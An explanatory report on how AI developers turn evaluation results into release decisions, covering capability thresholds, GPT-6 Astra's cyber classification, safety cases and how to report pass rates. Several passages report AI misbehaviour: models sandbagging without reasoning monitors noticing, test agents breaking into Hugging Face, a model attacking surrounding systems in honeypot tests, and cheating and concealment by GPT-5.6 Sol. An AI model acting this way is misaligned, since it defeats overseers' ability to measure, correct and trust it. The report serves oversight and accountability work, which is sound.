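Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (14 October 2026) describes further work on the product's safeguards since April, so an answer collected in September may differ from the one the same question produced in late October.

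A paired test would settle most of this. The evaluators could put the same questions to both interfaces on the same days and look at the questions that only one interface answered correctly, as in the comparison of two versions. They would also have to decide whether a wrong answer next to a banner with the right link counts as a failure. It probably should if users need a correct answer, and perhaps not if the harm to prevent is a missed deadline.

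Meta made the same argument in February 2024, when it called the findings of a similar test "meaningless" because they didn't exactly mirror what a person using a chatbot would see (Fortune, 2024). Bloomberg (2024) also noted that developer interfaces do not exactly represent what consumers get. This difference is a reason to test the product as well, but a developer who dismisses such results should be able to show how the product answers the same questions.

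Testing the consumer product directly is possible, though slower. For States United's *AI and Elections*, researchers collected 402 responses in early 2026 from a free ChatGPT account and Google's AI search. They used Google's AI search both in a private browser window and through an account with a history of reading election-sceptical pages. Testing this way is much closer to a voter's experience, but with so few responses, differences between services or states have wide margins of error. A team that needs thousands of runs can use the developer interface for most of them if it recreates the product's instructions and tools and checks a sample against the real website.

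Release gates for dangerous capabilities sometimes need test results both with and without safeguards. In April, Anthropic tested whether models could run a political influence campaign on their own. With safeguards and training, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks. The first result shows what users can get from the product, and the second shows what they might get if the safeguards failed.

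A developer that offers its model both as an app and through an API is releasing two systems. For a company that builds a voter-information service on the model, the right test may be the one run without the app's banner and instructions, and the app's score would be misleadingly high.

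## How frontier AI developers use evaluation results in release decisions

The company with the customer-service agent blocked the release because the agent scored 87.6%, below the required 90%. The largest AI developers seldom use a numerical cutoff like this for dangerous capabilities. They describe each capability in words, test the model for signs of it, and ask senior staff to judge whether the results match the description. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain such capability thresholds, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of the nine, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most of the others.

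### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
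| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

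Only the last cell contains a measurable rate, and no benchmark would produce it. To measure it, someone would have to decide what counts as a generation and how long one would have taken in 2024.

OpenAI compares scores on automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are levels set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't give their values. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If no test reached its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further. Otherwise it can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.

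The group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. A committee of the board oversees the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies much of this to legal duties in California and the European Union. It replaces the two thresholds with three tiers of risk, and its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. It also sets a lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in the older document. These figures define the harm OpenAI wants to prevent, so test scores can't be compared with them directly. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees the risk for EU purposes.

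### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also states its thresholds as capabilities. Under the 2025 versions, staff wrote a report on what a model could do, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model had crossed a threshold and whether to release it. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, so crossing a threshold no longer obliges the company to stop while its competitors carry on.

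Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the February 2025 version, evaluators run early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold set low enough that a model reaches it before the critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company prepares a response plan, and a governance body such as its AGI Safety Council decides whether to approve it.

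The alert threshold includes a margin because a model may improve between two tests. The size of that margin is an estimate, and a developer that tests every few months needs a wider margin than one that tests every week.

### Why a low score proves less than a high one

A model can fail a task because it wasn't given the right tools or instructions, so its measured score is a minimum for what it can do, provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answers. To argue that a model lacks a capability, a developer has to show that the model's best possible score isn't much higher than its measured score.

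In the hypothetical test of breaking into computer networks, the model succeeded in 6% of runs, below the release gate's limit of 10%. If better tools would have raised its success rate to 15%, an attacker could build a system that exceeds the limit, even though 6% was accurate for the system tested. More runs with the original tools would not have revealed this.

Developers try to test the model at its best, which they call elicitation. OpenAI uses the highest capability settings, the best agent software available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, it may also train the model further on the dangerous task, because outsiders could do the same. Even so, it treats the results of each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better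 ways to use a model after its release.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when evaluators told the model to underperform without being noticed, the monitors that read its written reasoning did not catch it. This was an adversarial test, and the card presents no evidence that the model held back in its capability tests. But a developer can no longer rule out a capability because scores are low and the written reasoning shows no sign of sandbagging. Under the framework, the developer responds to sandbagging by finding a test method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound for the model's real ability.

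These difficulties explain why developers sometimes assume that a model has crossed a threshold when their tests can't rule it out. OpenAI says it has made this assumption without direct evidence of the capability. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological and other weapons. It could no longer clearly show that the model was below the relevant threshold, though it had not established that the model had crossed it.

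The case for assuming that a model has a dangerous capability is that wrongly ruling it out would do much more harm. If the assumption is wrong, users get some needless refusals and the company spends money unnecessarily, but a developer that wrongly rules the capability out releases a dangerous model without the safeguards. The assumption also saves time, because proving that a model can help a novice make a weapon may take a long study with human participants.

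If a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, assumes that it has, and stops measuring, the developer won't know whether the model is just below the threshold or far above it. These two cases may need very different safeguards.

### From a perfect score to a release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The steps from its test scores to its release are unusually easy to follow because OpenAI described them both in the system card and in a post two days before the release.

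OpenAI made its first decision before it had most of the evidence. After internal tests in early August, it said it could not rule out that the model had critical capabilities. It therefore slowed work on the model and began further testing, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This result still falls well short of the Critical threshold, which concerns flaws that nobody has found yet (zero-days), because attacking a known flaw is easier. Astra may also have read about the known flaws in ExploitBench's tasks during training. OpenAI decided that this risk of contamination was serious enough to justify a new test.

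The new test used 20 severe flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all of which had become public more recently, between June and August. Astra took control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. Its success on these newer flaws removes much of the doubt about contamination, though 20 tasks on one piece of software can't establish a precise success rate for flaws in general. OpenAI ran the test with the access it planned to give approved security professionals, which is the right choice for a danger gate because the ordinary product restricts the model.

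During this test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws in the software and used them as part of an attack. A pass rate does not capture this, because the run would have counted as one pass at most, the same as a run that used the flaw the evaluators had in mind. However, the two flaws are stronger evidence about the Critical threshold than the perfect score, because they are examples of what the threshold describes.

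OpenAI then had experts direct the model to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model built a complete attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

The conclusion then depended on how OpenAI read the threshold. The framework requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. The post describes success against a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system, and people could disagree about whether three counts as many. The framework also requires that the model work "without human intervention", but the post's summary says that no person has to guide each step, which is a little weaker. OpenAI read both conditions in the way that classified the model as more dangerous. A company that wanted to avoid the designation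 could have read the conditions more strictly and cited the same results.

OpenAI writes that its investigation "all together" led it to conclude that Astra meets the threshold. It did not use a formula to combine the evidence. The conclusion seems right, given the unknown flaws and the complete attacks.

Reaching Critical did not block the release, but made it depend on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework sets no numerical threshold for this. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts were deliberately hard, so the remaining 8.5% does not estimate how often ordinary users would get such help. But an attacker can retry, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts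 would be 59%.

OpenAI accounts for retries in another test, which measures pass^k for safe responses against an automated attacker that adapts to the model's answers.

The model's refusals are also only one of the safeguards. Separate classifiers look for misuse, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Someone had to judge that these other safeguards would catch enough of what the refusals missed. How much they catch depends on whether they fail independently of the refusals, and a prompt that tricks the model may well get past a classifier too.

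The other risk was that Astra might attack something on its own. That summer, agents running an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests that gave a model hard or impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is convincing evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence of how Astra behaves in use, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

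The process from "cannot rule out" to release took less than four weeks. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. It was also up to OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, to judge whether this counted as a halt.

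### Safety cases and earlier gates

The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before OpenAI had released the model, so no release gate could have prevented it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than its existing framework and would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

By November, OpenAI had described a staged process in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and use by the public. A model needs a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI aims to contain the model, so frontier training now runs without live internet access. Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended, and monitors it closely afterwards. For public release, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale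 misuse.

According to OpenAI, Astra had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and OpenAI restricted access for an initial period. The tests were gates in the full sense, since a bad result would have blocked that use. They also came when the company had less to lose by stopping than it would just before a launch.

The reviews are meant to draw on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

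In a safety case, a pass rate is evidence for one claim within a larger argument. For Astra, the main claim would be that releasing the model won't lead to severe cyber harm. This would rest on at least two narrower claims: that malicious users can't get dangerous help from the model, and that the model won't attack anything on its own. The 91.5% refusal rate would support the first claim, and the honeypot tests would support the second. Whoever writes the case would also have to explain why 91.5% is enough when combined with the classifiers and access limits. A critic could then challenge that step, as the outside reviewers did with Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme.

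A written safety argument can still be unsound. Aviation engineers can draw on decades of failures in similar parts, but an AI developer has to argue about a model with abilities that no earlier model had. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, accepts this and describes safety cases as an aspiration the company is working towards. For now, OpenAI wants to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

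### A threshold met on a forecast

A developer can also declare a threshold met without a test result that shows it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was below the threshold for automating AI research. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It said it had not observed such a speed-up from current models.

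The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it. Including expected acceleration makes sense because the danger could grow quickly and safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof may not have time to build them.

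The policy's 2025 wording quantified the acceleration as two years of progress in one, measured against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. No benchmark measures this directly. It requires an estimate of how fast models are improving now and, for a forecast, how fast they will improve next year.

Five days before the filing, METR had published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

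METR's factor of two differs from the policy's because it uses a different starting period. It also applies only to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to score and train on. Progress on messier research work may be slower. Still, the direction is clear, and it is significant that an outside evaluator with inside access found the company's own report too low.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's concern was that this evidence could help other developers speed up their own research. The concern is fair, since the danger in question is that AI research accelerates everywhere at once. But the redactions also shield Anthropic from criticism, and outsiders have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports its estimate.

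A week after Anthropic's filing, OpenAI reached a similar point with a model release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the release's system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for saying this plainly, but doubts that the extra monitoring would be enough when it mattered most. He also expects test results to become more misleading, because the new model showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

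### Fixed numbers or expert judgement

The best argument for a fixed number is that outsiders can check it. If a developer publishes a limit of 50% on a named test before running it, and the model scores 60%, anyone can see whether the developer took the promised action. Outsiders can't check "sufficiently minimize" this way, because two honest experts could disagree about Astra's safeguards, and a year without a disaster wouldn't settle who was right.

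A numerical threshold is also harder to relax under commercial pressure. The *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must announce the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether the added risk is meaningful.

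However, a numerical limit is only as reliable as the test behind it. ExploitBench could no longer measure any improvement once Astra had scored 100%, and OpenAI had reason to doubt that score. A release gate based on that benchmark would have needed a new test and a new limit within weeks. Cheating can also make a score nearly meaningless, as METR found with its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that knows the limit can also stay under it by testing with weaker tools, which is much easier than making a model safer.

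Expert judgement can use evidence that nobody planned for, such as the two unknown flaws that Astra found, but it can also fail badly. When the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which did not include this test. A crude rule requiring monitoring for every test with tools would have covered it, and OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its more capable models.

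Rules written in words go out of date, as numerical thresholds do. According to Constantin, most of the *Preparedness Framework* dates from December 2023, and OpenAI now considers it a poor fit for the systems it is building. An outdated threshold is usually easy to notice because every new model scores 100%, but people can keep applying an outdated description for years by reinterpreting it each time.

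Outside experts can make it easier to hold developers accountable for their judgement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot has procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors see far more than an outsider would, but OpenAI still decides whether to release a model.

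The two approaches also work together if the number sets the default decision and people have to justify any departure from it. OpenAI already does this during training. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Similarly, a release gate could block any model that scored above a published limit unless named people explained in writing why it was safe to release. A score below the limit would count in the model's favour only if the developer could show that its tests had measured the model's best performance.

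## Reporting results so that others can check the decision

A pass rate of 93.3% can come from 168 passes in 180 runs or 14 passes in 15. The 95% interval is 88.7% to 96.1% for the first result and 70.2% to 98.8% for the second, so a reader who sees only the percentage can't judge how much to rely on it. Adding the counts helps, but the reader still wouldn't know that the customer-service company planned 200 runs, or that the agent copied its answers in nine of the 168 passes.

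To check a release decision, an outsider has to recompute the pass rate and see whether the company applied the gate it had set. The information needed usually fits on a page or two.

### The minimum an outsider needs

The report should give the numbers of planned, started, scored and excluded runs, with a reason for each exclusion. It should count started runs separately because a team can stop a test early. An agent with a true pass rate of 88% has a 44% chance of scoring at least 90% on its first 50 runs, but a 23% chance of doing so on all 200. Stopping when the rate looks good therefore gives an agent below the required pass rate extra chances to pass the gate, and readers can't tell from the final count that this happened.

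The pass rule has to be specific enough that someone else could grade a saved run and usually reach the same verdict. "The agent resolved the request" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether an agent that made a payment before checking the customer's identity should pass. Readers also need the number of runs per task, since 1,000 runs spread over 200 tasks provide much less evidence than one run of each of 1,000 tasks. Any uncertainty interval should be reported with the method used to compute it and whether it applies only to the tested tasks or also to similar ones.

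If an AI model did the grading, the report should give the share of runs it passed among those human reviewers judged good, and the same share among those they judged bad. Overall agreement with the reviewers is a poor substitute, because if 95% of runs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with them 95% of the time.

The report then gives the exact version of the system and its settings, including safeguards and resource limits. It ends with the gate, the date the company set it, and the results that would have changed the decision. Without these last items, a reader can't tell whether the test could have blocked the release.

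### A specimen report

Here is what the company might publish about the customer-service agent, with invented dates and version number.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether to release the agent to customers |
| System | Version 1.4, with the model, instructions, tools and settings listed in the release manifest |
| Test | 200 tasks, one run each, on 8 June; no earlier release test of this version |
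| Pass rule | The right refund is in the database, and the agent verified the customer's identity first |
| Gate, fixed on 1 June | Pass rate of at least 90%, coverage of at least 97%, and no refund to the wrong person; timeouts and copied answers count as failures |
| Pass rate | 163 of 186 runs, or 87.6% |
| 95% interval | 82.1% to 91.6% (Wilson, for tasks of the same kind) |
| Coverage | 186 of 200 runs, or 93% |
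| Excluded runs | Nine sandbox crashes and five unreadable grader replies; scoring them would put the rate between 81.5% and 88.5% |
| Reruns | None, because 14 more passes could not have reached 90% |
| Critical failures | One refund to the wrong person, which a reviewer confirmed |
| Grader | Accepted 99 of 100 good runs and 30 of 100 bad runs that people had judged; the pass rate is not corrected for this |
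| Decision | Block |
| What would have changed it | With full coverage, 180 passes and no refund to the wrong person |

A flow table then follows all 200 runs to the reported rate.

| Step | Passed | Failed | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | – | – | – | 200 |
| Started | – | – | – | 200 |
| As first graded | 168 | 12 | 20 | 200 |
| Six timeouts counted as failures | 168 | 18 | 14 | 200 |
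| Nine copied answers changed to failures | 159 | 27 | 14 | 200 |
| Four wrongly rejected refunds changed to passes | 163 | 23 | 14 | 200 |

The reported rate is 163 ÷ (163 + 23), or 87.6%. Every row adds up to 200, so no run can drop out unnoticed. Clinical trial reports use a similar diagram to account for every patient from enrolment to analysis.

Readers who disagree with one of the company's choices can use the table to recalculate the pass rate without it. Excluding the timeouts gives 163 out of 180 (90.6%), and disregarding the audit gives 168 out of 186 (90.3%). Either rate would clear the 90% threshold, but the agent would still fail the gate's other two conditions.

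The company should want readers to see the grader's record, even though it is a weakness in the evaluation. Correcting for the grader's errors would lower the pass rate and strengthen the case for blocking the agent. If the company had released the agent at 91%, the same weakness would have been a serious objection to the release.

Readers can't tell from the tables whether the company judged individual runs correctly. To let them check, the company could remove customer details and publish the records of the 14 excluded runs and the 13 runs whose verdicts the audit changed. Those 27 records cover the judgements most open to dispute and are few enough to read in full.

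### What the published standards cover

Several standards and guides cover parts of this list, though they cover uncertainty in much more detail than excluded runs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and provide a three-page template. The criteria apply to the report rather than the test itself, so a developer can meet them by fully describing a bad test.

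The STREAM checklist is mostly similar to the specimen. It covers the number of tasks and runs, measures of uncertainty, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and any comparison of an AI grader with people or other graders. Developers should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

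Under two of the criteria, developers should report how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and describe any notable disagreements about what the results meant. The timing matters because a team that gets its results the evening before a launch can hardly act on them.

However, the checklist has no item for runs that ended without a verdict. The customer-service company could report its tasks, runs per task and interval without mentioning the 20 missing runs. A line for planned, scored and excluded runs would be easy to add to the next version.

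NIST took comments on AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, until 31 March 2026. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so the guide remains a voluntary draft. In the meantime, it has started on another kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft from 24 November, is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI, and uplift usually means how much AI help improves what people can do.)

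According to the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft covers statistical uncertainty, sharing data, and qualifying claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each task as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts (the full records of runs) as an emerging practice. Results for each task help readers check for exclusions, even without a rule about exclusions, because readers can count the tasks that have no result.

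The Princeton researchers want transcripts to be required for evaluating the safety of agents. They used an AI auditor to check transcripts from τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model, which the pass rates alone would not have shown.

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more attention to record-keeping. It recommends that evaluators report an interval or standard error, keep full logs of both the model under test and the AI grader, and label each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. The labels make it harder for a team to pass off a disappointing final test as debugging.

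When something goes wrong during a test, the guide advises evaluators to document the problem, consider rerunning the affected part and record what they did, but it leaves the choice of denominator to them. It also recommends an unusually thorough form of preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work with the model. Drafting a report with blanks for the numbers helps evaluators notice decisions they haven't made, such as how to count a timeout.

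Canada's industry department, ISED, published a companion post for the same network called *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and a statement of any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so there may be no statistical reason to think that a model that answers 87 correctly is better.

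That conclusion is right for 83 and 87. Even if the better model passed every question that the other one did, four extra passes would be too few for a significant difference (p = 0.125). But overlapping intervals don't always mean that a difference is insignificant. The intervals for 83 and 91 also overlap, yet the difference would be significant if the better model passed everything the other did plus eight more questions (p = 0.008). Readers can do this calculation only if evaluators publish results for each question, which is another argument for NIST's suggestion.

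The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the most legal weight of these documents because companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to the most capable models. The network's guide notes that evaluations under that chapter must have internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can get the same results). Excluding runs without explanation undermines all three, so a developer that follows the Code has good reason to explain any that are missing.

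The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to check its pass rate. If 5% of the verdicts were wrong, five random samples would miss all of them 77% of the time.

### How developers' reports compare with the standards

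In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and all three authors then met to resolve disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

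Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were each fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many. These figures use each developer's best results for one test.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some criteria did not apply to some tests. The quality also varied within reports. OpenAI's reporting was best for a test of laboratory knowledge, but it met only 8 of 22 criteria for a set of long questions about biological risk.

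None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how the developers tried to get the best performance from the model, and no concrete conditions that would falsify their conclusions. The last omission is the most serious for someone checking a release decision.

Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can mislead. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used but did not explain that an easier format might hide a difference between strong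 models.

A missing comparison can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests. This showed improvement but gave readers no way to judge how high the scores were. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version than the model had, which favors the model in that comparison.

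These findings need some caution because all three authors also worked on STREAM, and applying its criteria involves judgement. The reports also came out before the standard, so the developers could not have followed it. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were more detailed than most, so other developers at the time were probably less open. The results are still a useful baseline for spring 2025.

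Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked at far more results in much less depth. They combined existing databases into one record of 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, and checked automatically which details were present. Of about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and the limit on output length from 95.6%.

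I would not read the 96.5% as the share of developers who hide their settings, because Ghosh and colleagues could check only what had reached the databases, partly through automatic collection from leaderboards. If a developer gave the temperature in a footnote of a system card and nobody copied it into a database, the setting would count as missing. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both the developer and an outside party, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside parties. A figure of exactly zero suggests that the way the databases collected developers' results explains at least some of the missing settings.

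The same caution applies to the documentation of benchmarks. The median benchmark had information for three of the 28 desired fields (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the source that supplies most of those fields, so the median benchmark probably has no description there. A reader who relies on these databases still lacks the information, even if it exists elsewhere.

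The finding that few results are independently checked is more robust. Of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, 98.2% had a result from only one party. Results differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of all pairs with more than one reporting party, and in 51.9% of the 181 groups in which several organisations had used the same measure. The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores differ, although some of those differences will be due to chance, because the 5% threshold is not adjusted for the size of the test.

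Ghosh and colleagues also show how much a short label can leave out. A database may list a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH". That figure is the accuracy on one part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the benchmark, as reported in a collection by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Another score labelled "MATH" may come from different questions, so the two scores may not be comparable.

### Reasons for withholding details

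Some details are dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon may include correct answers that explain how to make one, and a full account of an attack that got past a model's safeguards would help others repeat it. ISED advises evaluators to describe how they created and validated a sensitive set of tasks, and to give invented examples instead of real ones.

Developers can often publish a real example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. Such an example would have helped readers of the Claude 4 report, which included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could not tell from the description whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan.

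Publishing tasks can also spoil a test, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. ISED therefore proposes keeping some tasks private and comparing a model's results on the public and private sets. Suppose a model passes 90% of 150 public tasks and 70% of 50 private ones. If the evaluators divided the tasks at random, this 20-point gap is strong evidence that the model has seen the public tasks or very similar ones. A 10-point gap could easily be chance, since the margin of error with 50 private tasks is about 12 points. The private set therefore has to be fairly large, and ISED says the risk falls substantially only if evaluators withhold a large proportion of the tasks.

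Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as the software they use to get the best performance from a model. Safety can also be a reason for secrecy, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of its research.

None of these reasons applies to most of the specimen report. Knowing that nine sandboxes crashed, or when a company set its gate, would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a product. There are exceptions, such as a table of how often safeguards failed against each kind of attack, which would show attackers where to start. But the total numbers of planned, scored and excluded runs are rarely sensitive, and a developer that withholds them should explain why.

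### Private access and outside auditors

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share sensitive details with an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the public report. Reed and colleagues accepted such statements in place of the missing details when they scored the three reports.

ISED describes a similar arrangement with three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results. Governments and other trusted bodies get more sensitive material under appropriate controls, and the developer gets everything it needs to fix the problems, including details of successful attacks. This is sensible, but the public then has to trust people who have seen material it can't, so the terms on which those people work become part of the evidence.

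METR disclosed that OpenAI had reviewed its report on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. Such a review can catch factual errors and protect secrets. The published report still described extensive cheating and the model's tendency to conceal misbehaviour. That is decent evidence that OpenAI did not use the review to remove bad news, though readers can't know what METR might have written without the agreement.

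An outside evaluator should state who paid for the work, what the developer let it see, and whether the developer could delay or change the report. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum (a group of organisations that test AI systems), sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It complements STREAM, because a detailed report is less convincing if the developer controlled what its author could see or publish.

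Outside auditing is about to become more common in the United States. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines follow from voluntary commitments the companies made in September.

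An audit of internal controls could check only that a company has a release procedure and follows it, not whether the evaluation results justified a particular release. The companies will also hire their own auditors, as they do for their accounts, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

Checking a pass rate would add little work to such an audit. For the customer-service agent, an auditor with access to the logs could count all 200 runs, read the 27 disputed ones and regrade a random sample of the rest. The auditor could also compare the gate with the copy dated 1 June and confirm that the company had tested the version it planned to release. It could then publish a short statement of what it had checked, which figures it had confirmed and what it had not been allowed to see. With that statement, the company could publish the two tables in full while keeping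 its tasks and transcripts private.
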